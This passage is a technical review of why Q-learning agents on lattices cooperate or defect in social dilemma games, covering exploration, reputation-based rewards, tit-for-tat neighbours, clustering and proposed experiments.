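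The exploration rule helps explain this persistence. Permanent mutual cooperation is worth 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15. If a player's value for defection is still near zero, it tries defection only about once in three million rounds at the exploration temperature used. An ε-greedy player with ε = 0.02 tries it once in a hundred turns, however bad it seems. The lattice learners should therefore not keep cooperating for millions of steps merely because they have not tried defection.

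In this model, the long cooperative phases appeared when values started around zero and vanished when they started around 25, the highest possible long-run value. Optimistic starting values had the opposite effect in Banchio and Mantegazza's simulations, where they helped to sustain cooperation. The effect of starting values therefore depends on the exploration rule and cannot be assumed for a lattice.

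After cooperation broke down, the pair began to oscillate instead of settling on defection. Suppose player 2 mostly defects. It seldom updates its value for cooperation, so that value is slow to catch up with what cooperation would now earn. Once it does, player 2 cooperates more. Player 1 then earns more from both actions, but its value for defection rises faster because it defects more often, so it almost stops cooperating. This lowers player 2's payoffs, and the roles reverse. Researchers call this the moving-target problem, because each learner adapts to behaviour that the other is already changing. With the settings used, oscillations persisted when the discount factor was above about 0.75.

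Goll and colleagues studied only two players, but the problem also affects how we interpret a steady cooperation level on a lattice. If 10,000 players changed their preferences at different times, the changes would largely cancel in the average, so f_C could remain stable even if individual players never settled.

### Whether the same errors can sustain cooperation on a lattice

A lattice player could make the same mistake as the pairs if its neighbours tended to cooperate when it did. How strong this tendency must be depends on the game. Suppose that 20 per cent of players cooperate. In the weak dilemma with b = 1.4, a player earns more on average in the rounds in which it cooperates if each neighbour cooperates in more than about 26 per cent of those rounds, and therefore in less than about 18.5 per cent of the rounds in which it defects. In the donation game with B = 2 and c = 1, the two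 shares would have to differ by more than 50 percentage points, for example 65 and 9 per cent.

Small coincidences could therefore mislead players in the weak dilemma but not in a costly donation game. As cooperation becomes rarer in the weak dilemma, the incentive to defect shrinks towards a tie, so even weaker coincidences can mislead players. Together, ties and outdated values are the most plausible source of the low plateau.

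It is less certain that neighbours' actions coincide in this way. A defector earns more from a cooperating neighbour than a cooperator does, which could even make neighbours less likely to cooperate at the same time. Measuring how often they cooperate together would be a simple addition to the lattice simulations.

Unlike independent Q-learners, the 900 agents simulated in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Weng and Lee, 2026) shared a single deep neural network. It estimated the value of each action from the last actions of the agent and its four neighbours. The agents played donation games on a square lattice, with a cost c between 0.1 and 0.4 and a benefit of 1 + c. Cooperation fell as exploration during training increased, and the average difference between the values of the two actions shrank towards zero.

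These agents share a network, so they are not independent learners. Any two that observe the same actions have the same values, so a change in preference reaches the whole population at once. Separate Q-tables cannot couple agents nearly as strongly. When Weng and Lee randomly divided the agents into ten groups, each with its own network, cooperation was much lower overall but less sensitive to strong exploration. High cooperation under a shared policy is therefore not evidence that independent learners would cooperate.

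### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The table gives the expected effect of four changes to Mangold and colleagues' full-lattice simulation, if only one cause were at work.

| Change | Ties | Exploration | Outdated values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower S to slightly below 0 and keep P at 0 | Cooperation falls to about ε/2 | No change | Cooperation stays above ε/2 |
| Stop exploration and learning late in the run | Most cooperation remains | Cooperation falls to 0 | Most cooperation remains |
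| Update both actions' values at the same speed | Little change | No change | Cooperation falls |
| Start the tables at different values and run for longer | Results converge | Results converge | Results may differ for a long time |

Lowering S is a better test than raising P. Either change makes the payoff for mutual defection exceed the sucker's payoff, but if S falls and P stays at zero, universal defection still gives every agent a payoff of zero. Cooperation should then survive if Mangold and colleagues' explanation is right and collapse if the tie explanation is right.

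Exploration should stop only near the end of a run. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* cites work by Abada and Lambin that traces cooperation among pricing algorithms to exploration rates that shrink over time. If players kept learning without exploring, cooperators would no longer discover what defection pays, and the test could preserve cooperation. Weng and Lee avoid this problem by switching off learning for the last 5,000 of 100,000 steps, although their agents still choose with some randomness. Lattice researchers could freeze the Q-tables in the same way and also set ε to zero. Any remaining cooperation would then come from the players' preferences.

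On diluted lattices, the cooperation level should exclude isolated players. The share of neighbouring pairs in which both players cooperate would be even more informative, because it counts only cooperation that benefits someone.

For the last test, one population's Q-tables could start at 0 and another's at 28, the highest long-run value a player can reach when b = 1.4 and γ = 0.8. Runs of 2 million steps, a hundred times as long as Mangold and colleagues', would show whether the two populations reach the same cooperation level or still plateau at levels that depend on their starting values.

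## Which changes restore cooperation, and whether clusters form

Researchers have found several ways to raise cooperation among Q-learners on a grid, and each can be used to test why cooperation collapses. If players defect because they cannot see their surroundings, giving them information about their neighbours should raise cooperation even if the reward stays the same, and cooperators should begin to cluster. If players defect because defection earns a higher reward, cooperation should return only when a change makes cooperating worthwhile. If they defect because they learn under the wrong conditions, neighbours who respond predictably should be enough to restore cooperation without changing the game or the selfish reward.

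Few experiments change only one of these things. Some models that add social information also change the reward, which in effect changes the game.

### Rewards that include the neighbours' payoffs

Fan and colleagues gave self-regarding learners a reward that increases with their neighbours' payoffs as well as their own. Cooperation rose markedly, and cooperators and defectors tended to alternate on the grid in a chessboard pattern.

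A simplified version of this reward shows how the pattern can arise. Suppose a player in the weak dilemma adds a fraction w of its neighbours' payoffs to its own. If n of its four neighbours cooperate, its reward for cooperating minus its reward for defecting is

4wb − n(1 + w)(b − 1)

With b = 1.4 and w = 0.2, the reward for cooperating exceeds the reward for defecting by 1.12 − 0.48n, where n is the number of cooperating neighbours. Cooperating is therefore better with up to two cooperating neighbours, and defecting is better with three or four. Players surrounded by defectors learn to cooperate and players surrounded by cooperators learn to defect, which produces a chessboard. If w is above b − 1, here 0.4, cooperating is better everywhere and the chessboard should give way to full cooperation.

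Fan and colleagues say that the chessboard pattern increases players' payoffs. When half the players cooperate and b = 1.4, the average payoff is 2.8 if the pattern is perfect and 2.4 if the cooperators are placed at random. If everyone cooperated, each player would get 4.

When these players choose an action, they know no more about their neighbours than plain self-regarding learners do. The result therefore supports the reward-based explanation and shows that cooperation can recover without awareness of the surroundings.

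Players in Yang and colleagues' study see their neighbours' strategies. The study found that sharing information about the neighbours' payoffs as well significantly increased cooperation, and that a chessboard pattern appeared when the sharing had a suitable strength. The adjustable strength suggests that the neighbours' payoffs enter the reward. If so, players received a new incentive as well as new information, and a moderate incentive of this kind would produce a chessboard. The awareness argument would lead us to expect clusters instead.

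In the model of Zhao and colleagues, a player's reward gives more weight to its neighbours' payoffs when those neighbours have better reputations. Each player's reputation lies between 0 and 1. It rises by a fixed step when the player cooperates and falls by the same step when the player defects. If the neighbours' average reputation is r, the player's reward is (1 − r) times its own average payoff plus r times its neighbours' average payoff.

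The game is a donation game with cost c and benefit 1 + c. Zhao and colleagues show that cooperating changes the reward by

−(1 − r)c + r(1 + c)/4

The first term is the player's own loss, and the second is what its neighbours gain. Cooperating gives the higher reward when r exceeds 4c/(1 + 5c), which is about 0.54 for c = 0.42. In the simulations, the population could reach full cooperation at costs up to 0.42. At a cost of 0.47, some runs ended in full defection, and in others about 80 per cent of players cooperated.

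Snapshots at this higher cost show clusters of cooperators that either grow and merge or shrink and vanish. In the reward rule, r is roughly the share of a player's neighbours who cooperate, because lasting cooperators have reputations near 1 and lasting defectors near 0. At c = 0.42, a player needs three cooperating neighbours for cooperating to give the higher reward. A lone cooperator among defectors has an almost purely selfish reward and learns to defect, while the reward of one deep inside a cluster depends almost entirely on its neighbours' payoffs.

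In Zhao and colleagues' model, the payoff matrix stays the same, but the reward formula shows that cooperating can increase the reward Q-learners maximize. This conflicts with their conclusion that reputation promotes cooperation by changing how players use social information, without directly rewarding cooperation. Ku and colleagues' players have similar information about their neighbours but a selfish reward, and at best about three in ten cooperate, even at a cost of only 0.1. Incentives therefore seem to explain the large difference between the two models better than information does.

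### Rewards for a good reputation

A reward can also include the player's own reputation. In the model of Du and colleagues, reputation ranges from 0 to 100, rising by one point each time the player cooperates and falling by one each time the player defects. The reward is a weighted average of the game payoff and the reputation, both scaled to between 0 and 1.

Cooperation rose with the weight on reputation at every temptation tested. At b = 1.05 and a weight of one half, cooperators gradually formed larger clusters, although small groups of defectors survived by exploiting their neighbors. The clusters were less compact than those that form under imitation. When only reputation counted, nearly everyone cooperated, but there is no dilemma in that case because the reward no longer depends on the game's payoffs and a player can raise it only by cooperating.

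The benefit of reputation disappeared when the discount factor was very close to 1. Du and colleagues suggest that distant rewards then obscure the immediate advantage of a good reputation. They also tried a discount factor of exactly 1, at which the Q-values grow without limit if rewards stay positive and so never settle.

Li and colleagues made changes in a player's reputation depend on the player's current reputation. In their main examples, cooperating adds three points to a low reputation and one to a high one, while defecting removes three points from a high reputation and one from a low one. When reputation had a weight of 0.1 in the reward, most players defected and the remaining cooperators formed small, compact clusters. At a weight of 0.6, cooperators with high reputations and defectors with low ones formed a chessboard pattern. At 0.9, nearly all players cooperated.

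They explain the chessboard by comparing the rewards from one round. With a reputation weight θ and the reputation changes just described, cooperating gives the higher reward if the number of cooperating neighbours is below

n* = 16θb / [100(1 − θ)(b − 1)]

At b = 1.5 and θ = 0.6, this limit is 0.72 cooperating neighbours, so cooperating is the better choice only if no neighbour cooperates. At θ = 0.9, the limit is 4.32. A player has only four neighbours, so cooperating is then always the better choice.

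This comparison leaves out the lasting value of a good reputation. On a perfect chessboard with θ = 0.6, a defector with no reputation receives 2.4 per round. If it started to cooperate, it would receive about 1.7 at first. Its reward would rise with its reputation, passing 2.4 only in the eighth consecutive round of cooperation and reaching 5.2 at full reputation. An occasional exploratory move is far too short for the agent to learn this.

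The chessboard depends partly on how far ahead the players look, as well as on the reward. At Li and colleagues' discount factor of 0.8, permanent defection is worth 12 to this player and permanent cooperation about 10.7. At 0.9, the values would be 24 and about 25.6, so cooperation would be better if the player tried it for long enough. Li and colleagues found that lower learning rates and higher discount factors generally favour cooperation in their model.

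*Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Yao and colleagues, 2025) also used reputation to reshape rewards, and reports that its method increased cooperation partly by encouraging players with the same strategy to cluster. These reputation models support the reward explanation because they reward players for cooperating, but they do not show that a player with a purely selfish reward would cooperate if it knew its neighbours' reputations.

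### Noise in payoffs and choices

Random shocks to payoffs can raise cooperation without systematically rewarding it. Zheng and colleagues review a study that added Lévy noise, in which most shocks are small but a few are very large. Cooperation increased because cooperative actions gained an advantage in Q-value. This advantage did not appear without noise or with Gaussian noise, in which very large shocks are extremely rare.

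One possible reason is that learners correct overestimates faster than underestimates. If a shock makes a player overestimate the value of defecting, the player keeps defecting and soon corrects the estimate, but if the shock makes it underestimate that value, it stops defecting and has little chance to do so.

In the earlier example, a player with one cooperating neighbour has values of 7 for defecting and 6.6 for cooperating, with b = 1.4, α = 0.75 and γ = 0.8. A payoff shock of −0.6 lowers the value of defecting after defection to 6.55. The player then prefers to cooperate in that state, but a single exploratory defection restores the old ranking. A shock of −5 lowers the value to 3.25, and restoring the ranking then takes three such defections. At an exploration rate of 0.02, the player makes one in about every hundred visits to that state. Rare large shocks can therefore keep a player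 cooperating for much longer than frequent small ones.

If this is the mechanism, players cooperate more because they misestimate the payoff from defection. They have no new information about their neighbours and have not learned reciprocity. The reward explanation would also be incomplete, since learners can cooperate more even when the average incentive still favours defection.

Li and colleagues changed a different source of randomness, the exploration rate. Players explored more if their reputation was worse than their neighbours' and less if it was better. This raised cooperation even when reputation had no weight in the reward, and the effect was stronger when reputations also changed in the uneven way described above.

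The rule has a large effect on how often players act at random. At the strongest setting, with a baseline rate of 0.02, a player with the lowest possible reputation whose neighbours all have the highest explores in about 39 per cent of its turns. In the reverse case, it explores in about 0.1 per cent. A defector surrounded by reputable cooperators would therefore cooperate in about 20 per cent of its turns by chance alone, while the cooperators would hardly ever defect by chance. Some of the increase in cooperation may come from these unequal rates rather than from a learned preference. Setting exploration to zero at the end of a run, with the Q-tables frozen, would show how much of the increase the players had learned.

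### Neighbours who respond to defection

The clearest test of the third explanation changes the learners' neighbours but keeps the game and the learners' reward the same. In *Catalytic evolution of cooperation in a population with behavioural bimodality*, Q-learners with a cost of 0.1 observe their own last action and the number of cooperating neighbours. When all players are Q-learners, about 29 per cent cooperate. Ku and colleagues' players, who cannot see their own last action, reach about the same level at best, so seeing it seems to make little difference at a discount factor of 0.9.

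Sheng and colleagues then replaced some learners with tit-for-tat players, who each round pick one neighbour at random and repeat that neighbour's last action. When half the players followed this rule, 86 per cent of the population cooperated, and when more than 80 per cent followed it, almost everyone cooperated. With only tit-for-tat players, cooperation stayed near its initial level of one half because the players only copied one another, but including a few learners was enough to bring the population close to full cooperation.

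As described earlier, learners beside no tit-for-tat player preferred defection, while those beside two or more preferred cooperation in every state. The payoffs suggest why two neighbours make such a difference. Cooperating costs a learner 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 in the current round. Each tit-for-tat neighbour has a one in four chance of repeating that action in the next round, and a neighbour's cooperation is worth 1.1. At a discount factor of 0.9, the expected return from each such neighbour is

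0.9 × 0.25 × 1.1 ≈ 0.25

In the next round, one tit-for-tat neighbour returns less than the 0.4 cost of cooperating, but two return about 0.5. Cooperation can also spread through other tit-for-tat players and come back to the learner in later rounds, which may be why learners with only one such neighbour sometimes cooperate.

The finding that learners with two or more tit-for-tat neighbours prefer cooperation in every state may not hold in every mixture. In the half-and-half population, the average learner strongly preferred defection when all four neighbours had defected. About 69 per cent of learners in such a population have two or more tit-for-tat neighbours. If all of them preferred cooperation in every state, the others would need an implausibly strong preference for defection to produce that average. Both results still show that learners respond to reciprocating neighbours.

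In a variant where each player switched at random between Q-learning and tit-for-tat, cooperation came close to 100 per cent but later fluctuated. The learners found that defecting gave higher payoffs in the short run, and patches of defectors appeared. As tit-for-tat responses lowered the defectors' payoffs, the learners went back to cooperating.

These results support the third explanation, but they also fit a version of the reward explanation that counts later consequences, because cooperating with tit-for-tat neighbours earns more reward over time than defecting. They contradict only the stronger claim that a learner that maximizes its own reward must defect on every network.

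When players can also refuse partners, they can reverse defectors' usual advantage by depriving them of games. Ren and Zeng found that, at b = 1.2, cooperators earned 3.52 on average and defectors 1.44. During the first ten training episodes, two neighbouring cooperators agreed to play about 77 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for two neighbouring defectors.

Information helps these players because they can act on it. When players remembered only the latest round, cooperation fell from 64 to 19 per cent as b rose from 1.2 to 1.22, but it stayed high when they remembered four rounds. Even with the longer memory, cooperation fell from 98.7 per cent at b = 1.2 to 29.4 per cent at b = 1.26. Partner choice therefore gives some support to the awareness argument, but it also changes the game by letting players exclude defectors. These players' rewards also include a comparison with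 population-wide payoffs, which makes it even harder to attribute the cooperation to information alone.

Where players learn may matter too. According to Zheng and colleagues' review, Wang, Shi and Zhou (2025) found that spatial reciprocity emerges among reinforcement learners only when players interact and learn within overlapping local neighbourhoods. Wu and Wang's imitators also had to copy players fairly close to them. But overlap cannot be enough for cooperation. A plain self-regarding learner's interaction and learning neighbourhoods are the same, because it learns only from games with its nearest neighbours, and it usually defects.

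### Whether learners need clusters

Pictures of a grid can be misleading about clustering when cooperators are rare or very common. Ezaki and Masuda measured assortment, which is the probability that a cooperator's neighbour cooperates minus the probability that a defector's neighbour cooperates. It is positive when cooperators cluster, near zero when they stand at random sites, and negative when they alternate with defectors.

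Ezaki and Masuda studied aspiration learners, which repeat actions that meet a payoff target. Assortment tended to be positive wherever fixed neighbours raised cooperation, and was about zero when players changed places after every round. This is evidence that clusters can help players that learn only from their own payoffs. Unlike Q-learners, however, aspiration learners can keep cooperating without finding out that defection would yield a higher payoff.

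Li and colleagues found that in their chessboard pattern, about 97 per cent of a cooperator's neighbours defected and about 95 per cent of a defector's neighbours cooperated. Assortment, the share of cooperators among a cooperator's neighbours minus the share among a defector's, is therefore 0.03 − 0.95, or −0.92, close to the minimum of −1. Cooperation was common even though cooperators had almost no cooperating neighbours.

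These figures also imply that slightly less than half the players cooperated. Li and colleagues report about 60 per cent cooperation in the chessboard regime, which is impossible with so many mixed pairs. At that level, at most two thirds of cooperators' neighbours can be defectors. The exact level is therefore uncertain, but the negative correlation between neighbours is clear.

In a public goods game, cooperators can also survive without forming clusters or a chessboard pattern. In *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning*, each player shares a pool with its four neighbours, and each contribution is one unit.

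The learners began to cooperate once the multiplier on contributions exceeded about 3.29, compared with 4.59 for Fermi imitators. A contributor gets back a fifth of the multiplied contribution, so the learners began to cooperate while still losing about 0.34 of each unit they contributed, whereas the imitators did so only when the loss fell to about 0.08. Just above their threshold, about 13 per cent of the imitators cooperated, in clusters that kept changing shape, while the learners who cooperated just above theirs were scattered evenly across the grid.

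When clusters sustain cooperation among imitators, cooperation usually falls at first and then recovers as the surviving clusters grow. Among the learners, it fell gradually and settled without recovering. A typical learner's Q-value gap in the state where most neighbours defect fluctuated around zero and was usually negative, so the player cooperated occasionally. The researchers conclude that cooperation among these learners does not rely on clusters. Their snapshots come from close to the threshold, where cooperators are still fairly rare, so measuring assortment at higher multipliers would strengthen the evidence.

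Sheng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion at a much higher level of cooperation. They saw no obvious clusters when 86 per cent of players cooperated, and they ruled out network reciprocity as the cause of the cooperation. Ku and colleagues also saw no obvious spatial pattern among their learners.

Many of these differences may be explained by how the payoff advantage of cooperating over defecting changes as more neighbours cooperate. If it grows, cooperators should do best together. If it shrinks, they should do best among defectors. If it stays the same, neither arrangement has an immediate advantage. The table applies this idea to the models whose rules are clear enough.

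| Model | Advantage of cooperating as more neighbours cooperate | Cooperation level | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, reputation and neighbours' payoffs | Grows | Full at costs up to 0.42 | Growing clusters |
| Ren and Zeng, partner choice | Grows if cooperators refuse defectors | 0.987 at b = 1.2 | Growing clusters |
| Fan and colleagues, neighbours' payoffs | Shrinks, in the simplified version above | Higher than for plain learners | Chessboard |
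| Li and colleagues, reputation weight 0.6 | Shrinks | About 0.5 to 0.6 | Chessboard |
| Du and colleagues, reputation weight 0.5 | Shrinks slightly | Higher than for plain learners | Loose clusters |
| Sheng and colleagues, half tit-for-tat | Stays the same within a round | 0.86 | No obvious clusters |
| *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning* | Stays the same within a round | Appears above a multiplier of 3.29 | Scattered cooperators |

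Du and colleagues found clusters, which do not fit the chessboard pattern. At b = 1.05, each additional cooperating neighbour barely changes a player's incentive to defect, and this effect may be too weak to create a chessboard. Their players also update simultaneously, so two neighbouring defectors can both switch to cooperation in the same round and then both switch back, whereas Li and colleagues' players update one at a time. Simulating each model with the other's updating scheme would show whether the timing of updates matters.

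Zheng and colleagues' review describes another exception, a chessboard-like pattern in a public goods game on hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two players. The pattern helped cooperation rise from zero to a moderate level but hindered the later rise to a high one. In an ordinary public goods game, contributing lowers a player's own payoff by the same amount however many others contribute, so the immediate incentive cannot explain the alternation. The pattern must also depend on what players observe and learn to expect from others.

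Having Fan and colleagues' learners play a donation game would directly test whether their chessboard depends on the incentives of the weak dilemma. In a donation game, a cooperator gives every neighbour the same benefit, so adding neighbours' payoffs to the reward makes cooperation equally attractive in every neighbourhood. If the chessboard does depend on the weak dilemma's incentives, it should disappear.

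Some Q-learners form clusters under selfish rewards, such as Mangold and colleagues' copiers and persisters, but those players take their strategies from their neighbours. For plain self-regarding learners in the weak dilemma, the incentive works against clusters because the gain from defecting grows with each cooperating neighbour. The incentive to defect is therefore strongest in the middle of a cluster, where an imitator would be least likely to defect.

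Li and colleagues found signs of this in their baseline model, with a fixed exploration rate and symmetric changes in reputation. Most defectors who switched to cooperation and kept cooperating for at least two more rounds had few cooperating neighbours. Reputation counted towards the reward in this baseline, so the same measurement in a population with purely selfish rewards would be a better test. If it gave the same result, incentives would explain why plain learners don't form clusters, and helping cooperators find one another would not be enough to keep them cooperating.
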